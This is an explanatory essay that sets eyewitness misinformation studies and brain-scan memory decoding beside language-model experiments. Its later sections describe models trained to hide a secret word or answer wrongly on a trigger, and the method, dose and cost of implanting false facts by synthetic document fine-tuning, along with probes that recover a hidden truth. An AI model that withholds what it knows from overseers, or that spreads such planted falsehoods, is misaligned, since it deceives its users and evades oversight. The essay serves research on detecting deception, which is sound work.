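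Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) made this point in their reply, *The Fate of Memory*, and cited an experiment by Benzing that replaced the two-way choice with betting. People spread 100 points over four tools according to how sure they were, so someone who was guessing could put 25 on each instead of being right half the time by luck. Misled people now did worse than controls even with the false tool off the list. But the effect was much smaller than on the ordinary test, and Loftus and her colleagues accepted that many people in the ordinary test had probably never encoded the original and were simply biased toward the suggestion.

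They also argued that a choice between hammer and wrench would fail to detect blended memories. In earlier work by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident and then read that it was blue. When asked to match its colour on a wheel of 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. Someone whose memory has shifted like that has kept only part of the truth, but would still choose correctly between green and red.

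### What the pooled results show

Payne and colleagues gathered 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 had found a significant effect individually, but across all 44, the controls averaged 75.8% correct and the misled groups 71.7%, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance.

By the formula above, a 4-point gap in scores means a gap about twice as large in how many people remembered the original item. If everyone who didn't remember was guessing evenly, about 52% of the controls remembered it and about 43% of the misled people did. On those assumptions, misinformation prevented roughly one in six of the people who would otherwise have remembered the item from doing so. That is a real loss, though much smaller than the original stop-sign scores suggest.

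The effect was larger in experiments whose controls did well, as expected, since people can't lose a memory they never had. It was also larger after a delay. In the cases that Payne and colleagues list, the average gap was about 7 points when the test came a day or more after the event and under 3 points when it came within the hour. Despite the wait, controls scored better in the delayed experiments, probably because the designers had made the items easier to remember so that people would still recall some of them. It is therefore unclear whether the delay or the stronger encoding produced the larger effect. Payne and colleagues also point out that researchers may not have published results in which misled people did better than controls.

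### Asking about each item on its own

In a forced choice, a person with no memory of the hammer may still pick it because they are quite sure there was no wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, avoided this problem by asking about each item separately. They showed 72 Stanford students the same office theft and gave them a list of 32 statements to mark true or false. For someone who had seen a can of Coke and read about a can of 7-Up, three statements scattered through the list each mentioned a different drink: Coke, 7-Up, or Sunkist, which was new.

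| Item in the statement | Controls who said they saw it | Misled people who said they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| Suggested (7-Up) | 24%, as for any new brand | 62% |
| New (Sunkist) | 24% | 24% |

Misled people were as good as controls at rejecting Sunkist, which may explain why the modified test showed so little effect. But they recognised the Coke much less often. They still reported seeing it nearly twice as often as they reported seeing a brand that had never appeared, so as a group they had not completely lost their memory of it.

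Because each item had its own question, people could accept more than one, and 19% of the misled group accepted both the Coke and the 7-Up. Tversky and Tuchin took this as direct evidence that both versions can coexist in memory. But some of those people may just tend to say yes, since 9% of the control group accepted both the real brand and a new one.

McCloskey and Zaragoza replied that people who remember only the 7-Up may reject the Coke because they assume there was just one can. Tversky and Tuchin thought this unlikely in a cluttered office, and cited a similar experiment by Belli (1989) that asked each person only one question per item. Belli's misled participants also recognised the original less often. Inconsistency between a person's answers can't explain that result, but someone who clearly remembers a 7-Up can still silently infer that there was no Coke.

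In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues tried to remove this problem by telling people that the written account contained errors and asking them to write down everything they remembered from either source. Someone who remembered both brands then had no reason to leave one out. In the first experiment, people still recalled the original less often in the misled cases (36.8%) than in the control cases (47.2%).

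About half of that gap could have come from guessing. Controls who remembered nothing tended to guess a brand and were sometimes right, whereas misled people could answer with the brand they had read. Belli and colleagues estimated this effect by repeating the procedure with slides that omitted the critical items. Guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time in the control condition and 2.8% in the misled one. A third experiment, with 288 people, included such slides in its design. Misinformation reduced recall of items people had seen, but their guesses about items they hadn't seen were right equally often in every condition. This is about the best evidence available that misinformation made a stored detail harder to recall, since neither guessing nor deference to the experimenter explains the result.

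### Remembering a detail and forgetting its source

People may also remember a false detail well but be mistaken about where it came from. According to the source-monitoring account, people infer a memory's source from how vivid the memory is, what surrounds it and whether it fits, because memories don't carry reliable labels such as "seen in the slides" or "read in the story". Someone who pictured a screwdriver while reading can later remember seeing one.

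Belli and colleagues tested this with 77 high-school students. The test instructions made it very clear that the story had included false details, and the students then answered two questions about each item, one on what the slides had shown and one on what the story had mentioned. They reported the false detail 103 times. In 33 of those cases (32%), they said they had seen it in the slides, usually while also saying, correctly, that they had read it. Guessing can account for only some of these errors, because students said they had seen the false detail for 21% of the items on which the story had misled them, compared with 6% of the control items, where the story had not mentioned it.

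Such a person may also have an intact memory of the original. A source error is a mistake about where the false detail came from, and by itself it does not show whether the memory of the true detail survived.

### What a warning can restore

If the truth is still in memory, a warning given after the misinformation might help witnesses recover it. A warning given before they read the misleading story could just make them read more carefully, but one given right before the test can only change what they retrieve and report. Late warnings are therefore useful for testing whether the truth is still in memory, as well as being a practical remedy.

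In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) pooled 25 papers on such warnings. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, dividing the odds of a correct answer among controls by the odds among misled people, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. In direct comparisons, the ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. They describe this as a reduction to 43% of the original size, which if anything understates the reduction, because a ratio of 1 already means no effect. If controls score 70%, these ratios imply that misled people score about 41% without a warning and 61% with one. The warnings barely reduced accuracy among controls.

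Some experimenters warned people only that the account might contain errors. In 1990, Lindsay introduced to this field a method in which experimenters tell people that the story contains no correct answer to any question on the test, so anything they remember reading must be wrong. At the extreme, Wright (1993) told people that the woman in the slides had not had cereal with her breakfast, and the effect almost disappeared. Across studies, however, being more specific didn't reliably help. Warnings worked best when experimenters explained why they had planted false details, as in a debriefing, but only three studies had tried this.

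Much of the recovery from 41% to 61% may not be recovered memory. In the bottom row of McCloskey and Zaragoza's arithmetic, misled people score 45%. If a perfect warning made everyone ignore the suggestion, the score would return to 70%. Only 10 points of that 25-point gain would come from people who remembered the true sign but had deferred to the experimenter. The other 15 would come from people who never remembered it and went back to guessing. A warning that names the false answer also reveals the right one when there are only two choices.

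Nor can people always be relied on to warn themselves. Older studies reported that witnesses resist a blatant falsehood, and that noticing one makes them more careful about subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan tried to replicate both findings and could not, as Loftus (2025) reports in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*

### Erased or outweighed

The effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies from 1975 to 2025 with about 59,000 participants, estimates its size at 0.735 standard deviations. Results varied so widely between studies that the paper suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena, due partly to memory and partly to how people decide what to report.

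Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. They found the effect again, though it was smaller when the test used four options and betting. Then they reversed the order, so that people saw the misleading version first and the original second. If people choose the suggestion because it is the more active of two memories, it should have some advantage in either order. If later information overwrites or blocks earlier information, the misleading version should no longer affect memory of the original. The effect disappeared, which favours overwriting or blocking. But people tend to remember recent things better, and Wiechert and colleagues caution that the order alone could explain the result.

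Even a clean version of that experiment wouldn't distinguish overwriting from blocking. If somebody recalls the hammer after a warning or a better question, the memory was still there, but if nobody does, the memory may be gone or the right question may not have been asked. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar concluded that no experiment of this kind can rule out an intact memory that the witness can't recall. Some brain-scanning studies, which don't depend on what the witness reports, have found signs that both versions coexist.

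Recording a witness's memory before introducing misleading information lets researchers check whether a detail the witness later gets wrong was right at first. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026), 184 students watched a short video, played a computer game for 10 minutes and then described what they had seen. A day later, they read either a neutral or a misleading account and described the video again. The misleading account led to more errors.

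The same tests work on a language model. Suppose a model says that the Wenlow Bridge opened in 1937, and a researcher who knows it opened in 1934 wants to find out whether the model still stores the true year. Asking the model to choose between 1934 and 1937 repeats the stop-sign experiment, and an answer of 1937 would not show whether the model also stores 1934. The modified test offers 1934 and 1931, a year that no document gives for the opening. The researcher could also score each year separately, as Tversky and Tuchin did with the soft drinks, and see whether 1934 and 1937 both score higher than 1931. A copy of the model trained on no text about the bridge would serve the same purpose as Belli's blank slides, by showing how often the model picks 1934 by guessing.

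Each of these tests needs someone who already knows that the answer is 1934. An overseer who doesn't know could score every year from 1900 to 1950 and look for a second peak besides the one at 1937. Finding one would be a reason to look the date up, but the second peak might be another mistake.

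## Brain-scanning studies that try to read memory directly

The experiments on misled witnesses had to infer what people remembered from their answers. Some neuroscientists have tried to find the memory in brain scans instead, which is the closest human counterpart to probing a language model.

Brain-scanning studies of memory mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the small changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity. The scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a number for each one every couple of seconds. A researcher can train a classifier on those numbers just as on a model's activations. But each voxel's signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and lags their activity by several seconds, while a researcher can read every activation in a model exactly. So when a classifier finds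 nothing in a brain scan, the memory may be missing or the scanner may be too imprecise to detect it.

### Sixteen people and 400 faces

In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) asked 16 people to memorise about 200 faces, each shown for four seconds. About an hour later, the participants viewed 400 faces in a brain scanner, half old and half new. For each face they pressed one of five buttons, ranging from "I recollect studying this" to "I'm confident this is new", with two low-confidence answers in between. They answered correctly about 71% of the time.

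The classifier was a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, with 23,000 voxels as its inputs. The researchers left out the brain areas that control movement so that the classifier couldn't just detect which button a person was pressing. They trained it on nine-tenths of a person's trials, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested it on every trial.

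Among faces that people correctly called old or new, the classifier separated the old from the new with an average AUC of 0.83 and at least 0.76 for every person. On the trials where it was most certain, it was right up to 95% of the time.

In this comparison, the viewer's impression of whether they had seen a face before was always correct. A classifier that detected only that impression could therefore have done just as well as one that detected whether the viewer had really seen the face.

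People's mistakes make it possible to separate a face's true status from the person's impression of it. When the classifier has to distinguish old faces called old from old faces called new, it can use only the impression, because all the faces are old. Testing whether it can detect true status requires comparing old faces called old with *new* faces called old, since the person had the same impression of both.

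| Faces the classifier had to tell apart | What differed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Old called old, new called new | True status and impression | 0.83 |
| Old called old, old called new | Impression | 0.75 |
| New called old, new called new | Impression | 0.70 |
| Old called old, new called old (low confidence) | True status | 0.59 |
| Old called new, new called new (low confidence) | True status | 0.51 |

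An overall score can't reveal this difference. Suppose a classifier read people's impressions perfectly. Over all 400 faces, it would call 70% of the old ones old and 71% of the new ones new, because the people did. Its AUC for true status would be about 0.7, which looks respectable even though the classifier used only the viewers' impressions.

A probe on a language model needs the same treatment, so its test set has to include falsehoods that the model accepts. (Probes tested on the ordinary errors of unmodified models show a similar pattern.)

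### How much the low scores prove

The last two rows of the table cover only low-confidence answers, because confident mistakes were too rare. The average person confidently called only about 11 old faces new. Low-confidence answers include many guesses, which probably weakens any signal. When Rissman and colleagues limited the impression comparisons to low-confidence answers too, the scores dropped from 0.75 and 0.70 to 0.67 and 0.66. The fair comparison is therefore 0.67 and 0.66 for impression against 0.59 and 0.51 for true status, which is a smaller gap than the table suggests.

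The samples were also small. The 0.59 came from 13 people and the 0.51 from 14, with roughly 50 faces of each kind per person. The 0.59 was reliably above chance, but it may not reflect whether a face had been studied at all. Two faces that both get a hesitant "old" can still differ in how familiar they seem, and the studied ones are likely to seem a bit more familiar. Rissman and colleagues raise this possibility. Their classifier also did not reliably beat chance on this comparison when they trained it on other people's brain data.

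The individual scores behind the 0.51 average were consistent enough that the true average is unlikely to be much above 0.56. So this classifier could hardly tell forgotten faces from faces the person had never seen. Some of the forgotten faces may never have been encoded, which would have left no memory of them to read.

But a second experiment shows that a classifier can also fail when the brain does respond differently to familiar faces. Seven new people rated faces for attractiveness, without knowing that a memory test would follow. In the scanner, they first judged only whether each face was male or female. The classifier's AUC for telling old faces from new ones was 0.56, not reliably different from chance. Although the signal was too faint to read from a single face, averaging over many trials showed that some visual and memory regions responded less to the old faces, which is a usual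 sign that a person has seen something before.

When the same seven people instead reported whether they remembered each face, the AUC rose to 0.71. Their reports were right about 79% of the time, so detecting their impressions would be enough to explain that result.

The person being scanned can also interfere with the reading. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes a later study in which people tried to hide which faces they knew. They treated familiar faces as new, and when they saw a new face, they thought of somebody it resembled. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

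### Confident mistakes

Confident mistakes matter most in court, but the face experiment had too few of them to test. Other studies produce more of these mistakes by using word lists. People who hear "candy", "sugar" and "chocolate" often remember hearing "sweet", which wasn't on the list. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) discusses a scanning study of this kind by Kim and Cabeza. Confident true memories came with more activity in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure central to remembering events, while confident false memories came with more activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions.

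So the brain can respond differently to true and false memories that people hold with equal confidence. However, the paper's analysis of the confidence ratings suggests that people recollected the true words, while the false ones only seemed familiar. That is again a difference in what people experienced that happened to match the truth. The paper predicts that the hippocampus should be involved in both true and false memories where false recollection is more common.

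Murphy and Rissman cite a review that found considerable overlap between the brain networks behind true and false memories. Many studies also find differences, such as more activity in sensory regions for true memories, but the evidence for that difference is mixed, and no single brain region can serve as a test. Confidence, response times and people's descriptions of their memories have not reliably separated suggested details from real ones either, according to Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024) in *False memories in forensic psychology*.

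*Pupil response patterns distinguish true from false memories* (2023) is the one contrary result. It reports that how much people's pupils widened as they tried to recognise something depended both on whether they thought they had seen it and on whether they really had. If that holds up, the body registers some of the truth that the person misses, but a difference between averages is far from enough to judge a single memory.

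### Traces of the original beneath a false memory

Researchers disagree about whether misinformation erases the original memory. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) scanned people who were misled, unlike those who looked at faces, and found signs that it doesn't.

Fifty-seven students had their brains scanned during a full misinformation experiment. They watched eight events, such as a phone theft, each told in 50 images. Three hours later they read an account that changed 12 details in each event. For example, a man who had taken a blue candy box now took a red one. The next day the students chose between the original detail, the false one and a third that had appeared in neither version. They picked the false detail 42% of the time and the third option 14% of the time.

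The researchers then compared patterns of activity in the hippocampus between stages. If the pattern during the candy-box question resembles the pattern from viewing the original image more than it resembles the patterns from the event's other 49 images, some record of the original has probably come back. When people chose the false detail, the hippocampus carried patterns from both the original image and the false account. The original's pattern should not have appeared if the image had never been stored or if the false account had overwritten it.

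This is good evidence that something of the original survived, but it wouldn't be much help in spotting a false memory. False memories looked much like correct memories of details that the account had repeated accurately. When misled people nevertheless chose the original detail, the hippocampus showed no reliable sign of it at the test, though parts of the parietal cortex did. (The difference between right and wrong answers in the hippocampal trace of the original was not itself significant.)

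The comparison also doesn't isolate memory for colour. Of the 50 images, only the one of the blue box shows a man slipping it into a woman's bag, so a hippocampus that had kept this scene but lost the colour would still pass the test.

*Shared memories of event details in the human brain* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, closes that gap. People saw one of two versions of each event, so that some saw a man hide behind a lamp post and others saw him behind a tree trunk. The researchers then checked whether brain patterns were more alike between two people who had seen the same version than between two who had seen different ones, a difference that only the detail itself can produce. In this experiment, 43 people also described the events aloud before and after reading the misinformation.

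Among pairs of people who both kept recalling the true detail, two regions on the left side of the brain carried such a pattern during the final recall. Among pairs who had both adopted false details, no region of the cortex carried one, either during the final recall or when they first watched the event. Its absence during the first viewing is what one would expect if they had never properly taken the detail in.

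But the researchers had only 313 same-version pairs for false memories, against 3,492 for true memories, so they could easily have missed a weak trace. The method would also miss a detail that each person stored differently. Together, the two studies provide better evidence that the scene survives beneath a false memory than that the exact detail does.

### A warning before the misinformation

The other evidence for survival comes from a study of warnings. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) showed people 22 minutes of a silent film about a jewel robbery and tested them on 24 details. In the scanner, they then heard a spoken account in which a third of those details were correct, a third were wrong and the rest were vague. Before listening, 21 of them were told that nobody had been able to verify the account, while another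 22 got no warning. Everyone then took a final multiple-choice test with four answers per question.

| Final test | No warning | Warned first |
|---|---|---|
| Misled details answered correctly | 37% | 59% |
| False detail chosen for those questions | 52% | 29% |
| Vague details answered correctly | 63% | 64% |

The warning cut false answers by 23 percentage points and raised correct ones by 22. If warned people had just rejected the false detail and guessed among the other three answers, correct answers would have risen by only about 8 points, so most of the gain must have come from people who remembered the film. Because the warning was assigned at random, the unwarned group had presumably taken in the film equally well. Many of their errors therefore did not come from the false account filling a gap in their memory.

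During the misleading sentences, a right frontal region that earlier work links to storing where information came from was more active in people who had been warned. People with more activity there also later did better on the details they had been misled about (a correlation of 0.42). A left frontal region was less active in warned people throughout the account, which may mean they were paying less attention to it.

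Karanian and colleagues argue that these results count against the idea that misinformation overwrites the original memory. That goes too far for people warned before the misleading account, because the warning may have stopped them from storing the false detail as part of the film. A warning given after the account is a better test, and a third group in the same experiment, warned only then, also chose fewer false details than unwarned people.

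The scans from the final test fit this. The film was silent and the account was spoken, so activity in visual and auditory regions gives a clue to which source a person is drawing on. People who had been warned showed more activity in visual regions and less in auditory regions than people who had not. In this set-up, scans could provide some information about where answers came from, at least for groups.

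### People who know the details but weren't there

Police would like to use memory detection to tell whether a suspect was at a crime scene. In the usual procedure, the concealed information test, an examiner mixes a real detail of the crime (say, a stolen ring) with plausible alternatives (a watch, a bracelet) and looks for a stronger response to the real one. Many versions record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and look for a wave called the P300, which follows things that are rare, recognised and meaningful. Studies often report accuracy above 90%.

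The test detects knowledge, which people can also acquire innocently. Murphy and Rissman describe an experiment in which people who learned the target of a mock theft but never carried it out had practically the same responses as the thieves. *Effects of the combination of P3-based GKT and reality monitoring* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2013) compared people who caused a crash in a virtual environment with people who saw it and people who read about it. The size of the brain response varied with how well a person recognised a detail.

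Whole-brain scans also have trouble showing how a person learned a fact. In *Memory detection using fMRI* (2015), one group planned and carried out a mock crime, another only planned it, and a third learned half of the details innocently. Murphy and Rissman report that a classifier could identify who knew the details but could not reliably distinguish the three groups. In one network of frontal and parietal regions, some analyses found a difference between the group that carried out the crime and the group that learned details innocently. A scan may therefore carry a little information about how somebody learned the details, but an innocent person who knew them would still be at high risk of failing the test.

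A language model is always in the position of an informed innocent, someone who knows details of a crime only from hearing about them. Evidence that the model recognises a date does not show whether the date came from a plaque or from a careless website.

*Multi-voxel pattern classification differentiates personally experienced event memories from secondhand event knowledge* (2018) offers some more hopeful evidence. People looked at photographs from their own lives and from other people's, some of which they had seen the day before. Activity in one brain network better indicated whether a photograph came from the person's own life, and activity in another better indicated whether they had seen it before. Living through an event and seeing pictures of it evidently leave different traces in the brain. But people usually know which photographs show their own lives, so a harder test would use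 somebody who sincerely believes they lived through an event that they only heard about.

The opposite error is to treat a missing response as proof of innocence. Murphy and Rissman give the example of a victim found on a paisley-patterned couch. The killer might not recognise the pattern because the room was dark, or because they were drunk, frightened or looking elsewhere. Showing that a memory is absent is very hard, because a negative result could mean that the suspect wasn't there, didn't notice, forgot, or remembers in a way the test can't detect.

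In 2008, an Indian court convicted a woman of murdering her fiancé, relying partly on a scalp-recording test. She had sat in silence listening to statements such as "I got arsenic from the shop", and the software's output indicated that she had experienced the events they described. The investigators had written those statements from their own understanding of the crime.

### Memories from everyday life

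Memories of lived events are richer than memories of strangers' faces in photographs, and might be easier to read. Rissman, Chow and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding fMRI Signatures of Real-world Autobiographical Memory Retrieval*, had 16 students wear cameras around their necks for three weeks. About a week later, each student lay in a scanner and saw 300 short sequences of photographs, 180 from their own camera and 120 from other students'. A classifier achieved an AUC of 0.92 in distinguishing events the students correctly recognised from events they correctly rejected. It did about as well on the first week's events as on the third's.

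This is higher than the 0.83 for faces, but here too true status and impression always agree in the trials compared. The students were wrong on only 7% of trials, too few to analyse, so Rissman and colleagues left the errors out. The experiment therefore can't show whether a false memory of one's own life looks different from a true one. It gives some reason to doubt that it does, because a classifier trained on the earlier face experiment also worked on these memories. The common element is probably the experience of recognising something.

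*Eight Weddings and Six Funerals* (2018) has a similar limitation. It scanned 14 women while they judged whether sentences about highly emotional events were true of their own lives. Patterns across several brain regions distinguished what had happened to them from what hadn't, but the women's own judgments could have produced those patterns.

In all the research Murphy and Rissman reviewed, the experimenters knew the truth because they had staged the crime or chosen the photographs. An investigator has to guess which details a guilty person would recognise. A suspect who trained at a terrorist camp might not respond to a photograph taken from an angle they never saw, and a suspect who committed a different burglary from the one under investigation might respond to a picture of the tools.

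## Experiments that hide, omit or falsify a fact in a language model

Researchers who train a language model choose the text it learns from, so they have more control over what it stores than a psychologist has over what a witness remembers. They can train a model to withhold something it has stored, remove every document on a subject before training, or add thousands of documents that repeat one falsehood. These methods can produce, respectively, a withheld truth, an encoding failure and a false encoding. Researchers can then check what they find when they read the model's internals in each case.

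Researchers can choose the text a model is trained on, but that doesn't settle what the model stores. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that after training a model on false documents, researchers must still check whether it believes them, using essentially the same methods they would use to check any other belief of any other model. Such an experiment is only as reliable as the evidence that the model stored what the researchers intended.

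### A word the model must not say

An early way of hiding a fact was to build "quirky" models, as Mallen and colleagues did in 2023, that gave wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models' answers had a much higher AUROC for separating true statements from false ones when "Bob" was absent, and the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to host a word-guessing game, each with its own secret word, such as "smile". The training conversations consisted of hints and wrong guesses and never included the secret word. Each of these "Taboo" models had to work out its word from the hints, and it also learned never to say the word, even to a player who guessed it.

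Two of the methods for recovering the hidden word use the model's activations. The logit lens takes the step that turns a model's last layer into a probability for each word and applies it to an earlier layer. Cywiński and colleagues averaged these probabilities over a whole reply, excluded the words that the reply contained, and took the most probable word left. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researchers based their guess on the most active feature.

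| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten tries |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Trick prompts written by another model | 17.5% |
| Making the model finish "My secret word is", before any play | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per reply | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per reply | 75% |
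| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per reply | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per reply | 55% |

Reading the activations worked much better than asking the model, but the best method was to give a second model only the hints. It found 95% of the words with one guess per reply. The logit lens reached 75% only when allowed five words per reply, or up to 50 in all. Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on the second model's success, because a model with a hidden objective wouldn't give hints about it.

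That is reasonable, but the hints also made the secret words easier to recover with the logit lens. A model has to represent "smile" while it composes clues to "smile". A model that is withholding the opening date of the Wenlow Bridge may not compute the date at all while it writes about something else, in which case its activations don't contain the date. Cywiński and colleagues also read layer 32 because they had seen the secret words appear there. An overseer would first have to use known secrets to find a suitable layer.

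Models can also fail to output a fact they were never trained to hide. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues studied facts that ordinary models encode internally but rarely output. They measured knowledge by how often a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and compared rankings from its internal representations with rankings from its output probabilities. These omissions look more like failures of recall than withholding, and generating reasoning before answering may recover some of the facts, as it did for Calderon and colleagues.

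The Taboo models contained the truth, but the readings still missed some of it. The logit lens failed on a quarter of the replies, even with five guesses for each. An overseer who doesn't find a fact in a model's activations therefore can't conclude that the model never stored it.

### A subject missing from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents about a hazardous area of biology from the training data to create a real gap in the models' knowledge, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about that subject, and about as well on everything else.

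A low score could still mean that the knowledge was present but hard to reach. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the models further on text about the missing subject. When developers have only suppressed knowledge after the main training, a little more training usually brings it back. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes such suppression as a thin "wrapper" around an intact ability. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models that relied on suppression. The simplest explanation is that the filtered models had no knowledge of the subject to recover and had to learn it from the beginning.

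The models could still use information about the subject when it was in the prompt, so they had kept the ability to understand such text and lacked only the facts.

The speed of relearning is therefore one way to tell a suppressed fact from an absent one without a probe. It's not much help to someone who doesn't know the truth, because the retraining text has to contain it. The result probably also depends on removing a whole subject. If someone removed only the sentences that gave the bridge's opening date, a model might still work out 1934 from the date of the flood.

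### Forty thousand documents for one falsehood

Researchers usually implant a false belief through synthetic document fine-tuning. They use one language model to write many documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, generally one at a time. The facts spanned four levels of plausibility.

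| Grade | Example | What the original training text contained |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science that contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that contradicts it |
| Event before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
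| Event after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It included background and consequences so that documents based on it would agree on questions such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year. A language model then generated types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, at a cost of about $80 per fact.

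In early versions, the trained model brought up the false claim in unrelated conversations. To prevent this, the researchers mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training data and put a special tag at the top of each false document. The model then still learned the claim but mostly mentioned it only in response to relevant questions.

They compared this procedure with two quicker ones. The first was to write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a conversation) and keep the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes selected parameters to replace one association with another.

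### How the model uses its false fact

A model could learn to repeat a sentence without relying on it for anything else, so in most of the tests the researchers did not ask for the implanted fact. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

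Both the system prompts and the documents passed these tests on most facts, though the egregious ones were harder to implant. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asking them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented world.

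The researchers also implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out long chains of reasoning, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens to reason before answering. The extra reasoning hardly changed its belief in the false facts, and it switched between the true and false versions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

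The exception was a model trained on the cubic law of gravity. It used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers gave it a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. The model had access to both the false law and the correct one, and the form of the question determined which it used.

Later work suggests an implanted fact doesn't always have such wide effects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game whose choices depended on the same kind of fact, the false training raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points.

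Slocum and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. When they made the documents less varied while keeping their number at 40,000, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it less in other contexts. Variety seems to connect a false claim to the rest of what a model has stored. An overseer who asks only direct questions will learn little about how far a false belief has spread.

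### Why some falsehoods take hold

The probability a model assigned to a false claim beforehand was a good predictor of whether the claim could be implanted. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts in how well they were implanted. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much less predictive.

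It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents for a model to believe a plausible false fact, and more documents helped with egregious ones. Larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller models did. Belief was also stronger when the documents stated the claim plainly and, as Krestnikov's results would suggest, when they agreed with one another.

Surprisingly, the models absorbed the claim about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Unlike in the earlier experiments on reliable and unreliable sources, the models had no other training data that indicated which sources were reliable.

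Training on synthetic documents doesn't always work. O'Brien and colleagues tried it at scale in their work on hazardous biology and reported a negative result.

The date of the Wenlow Bridge would be easy to falsify by this standard. The years 1934 and 1937 are almost equally plausible, and replacing one with the other would not require changing anything else the model has learned.

### Documents that admit they are false

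The jewel-robbery experiment showed that people resist misinformation much better if someone warns them first. Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings would also work on a language model. They put a sentence at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary identifying exactly which claims were untrue.

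The labels weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others. The models could understand the labels, because they identified such a document as false when the researchers asked about it directly. Either they didn't use this ability when they learned from the documents, or using it didn't change what they stored.

One change prevented the model from adopting the false facts. The researchers trained it on synthetic conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation by telling the model that a set of facts was false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction for the tests, the model answered truthfully again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but did not change its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document.

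Unlike a witness who has been warned, a language model in ordinary training on text seems not to mark a detail as doubtful, at least when the claim is plausible given its earlier training. A newspaper correction in the training text that repeats a wrong date in order to deny it might therefore help teach the model that date. However, the experiment did not test corrections, and a real one would also give the right date.

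### What a standard probe finds

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of the truth in the activations. They trained a standard probe on layer 35 of the altered model, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then tested it on pairs of statements about each implanted fact. For the cake, one statement gave 450°F and the other 350°F.

The researchers counted a pair as a success for the implanted belief only if the probe scored the false statement as true and the true one as false. The probe did this for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues interpret a probe's correct identification of the falsehood as a sign that the model still "knows" the truth, and a high error rate as a sign of a genuine false belief.

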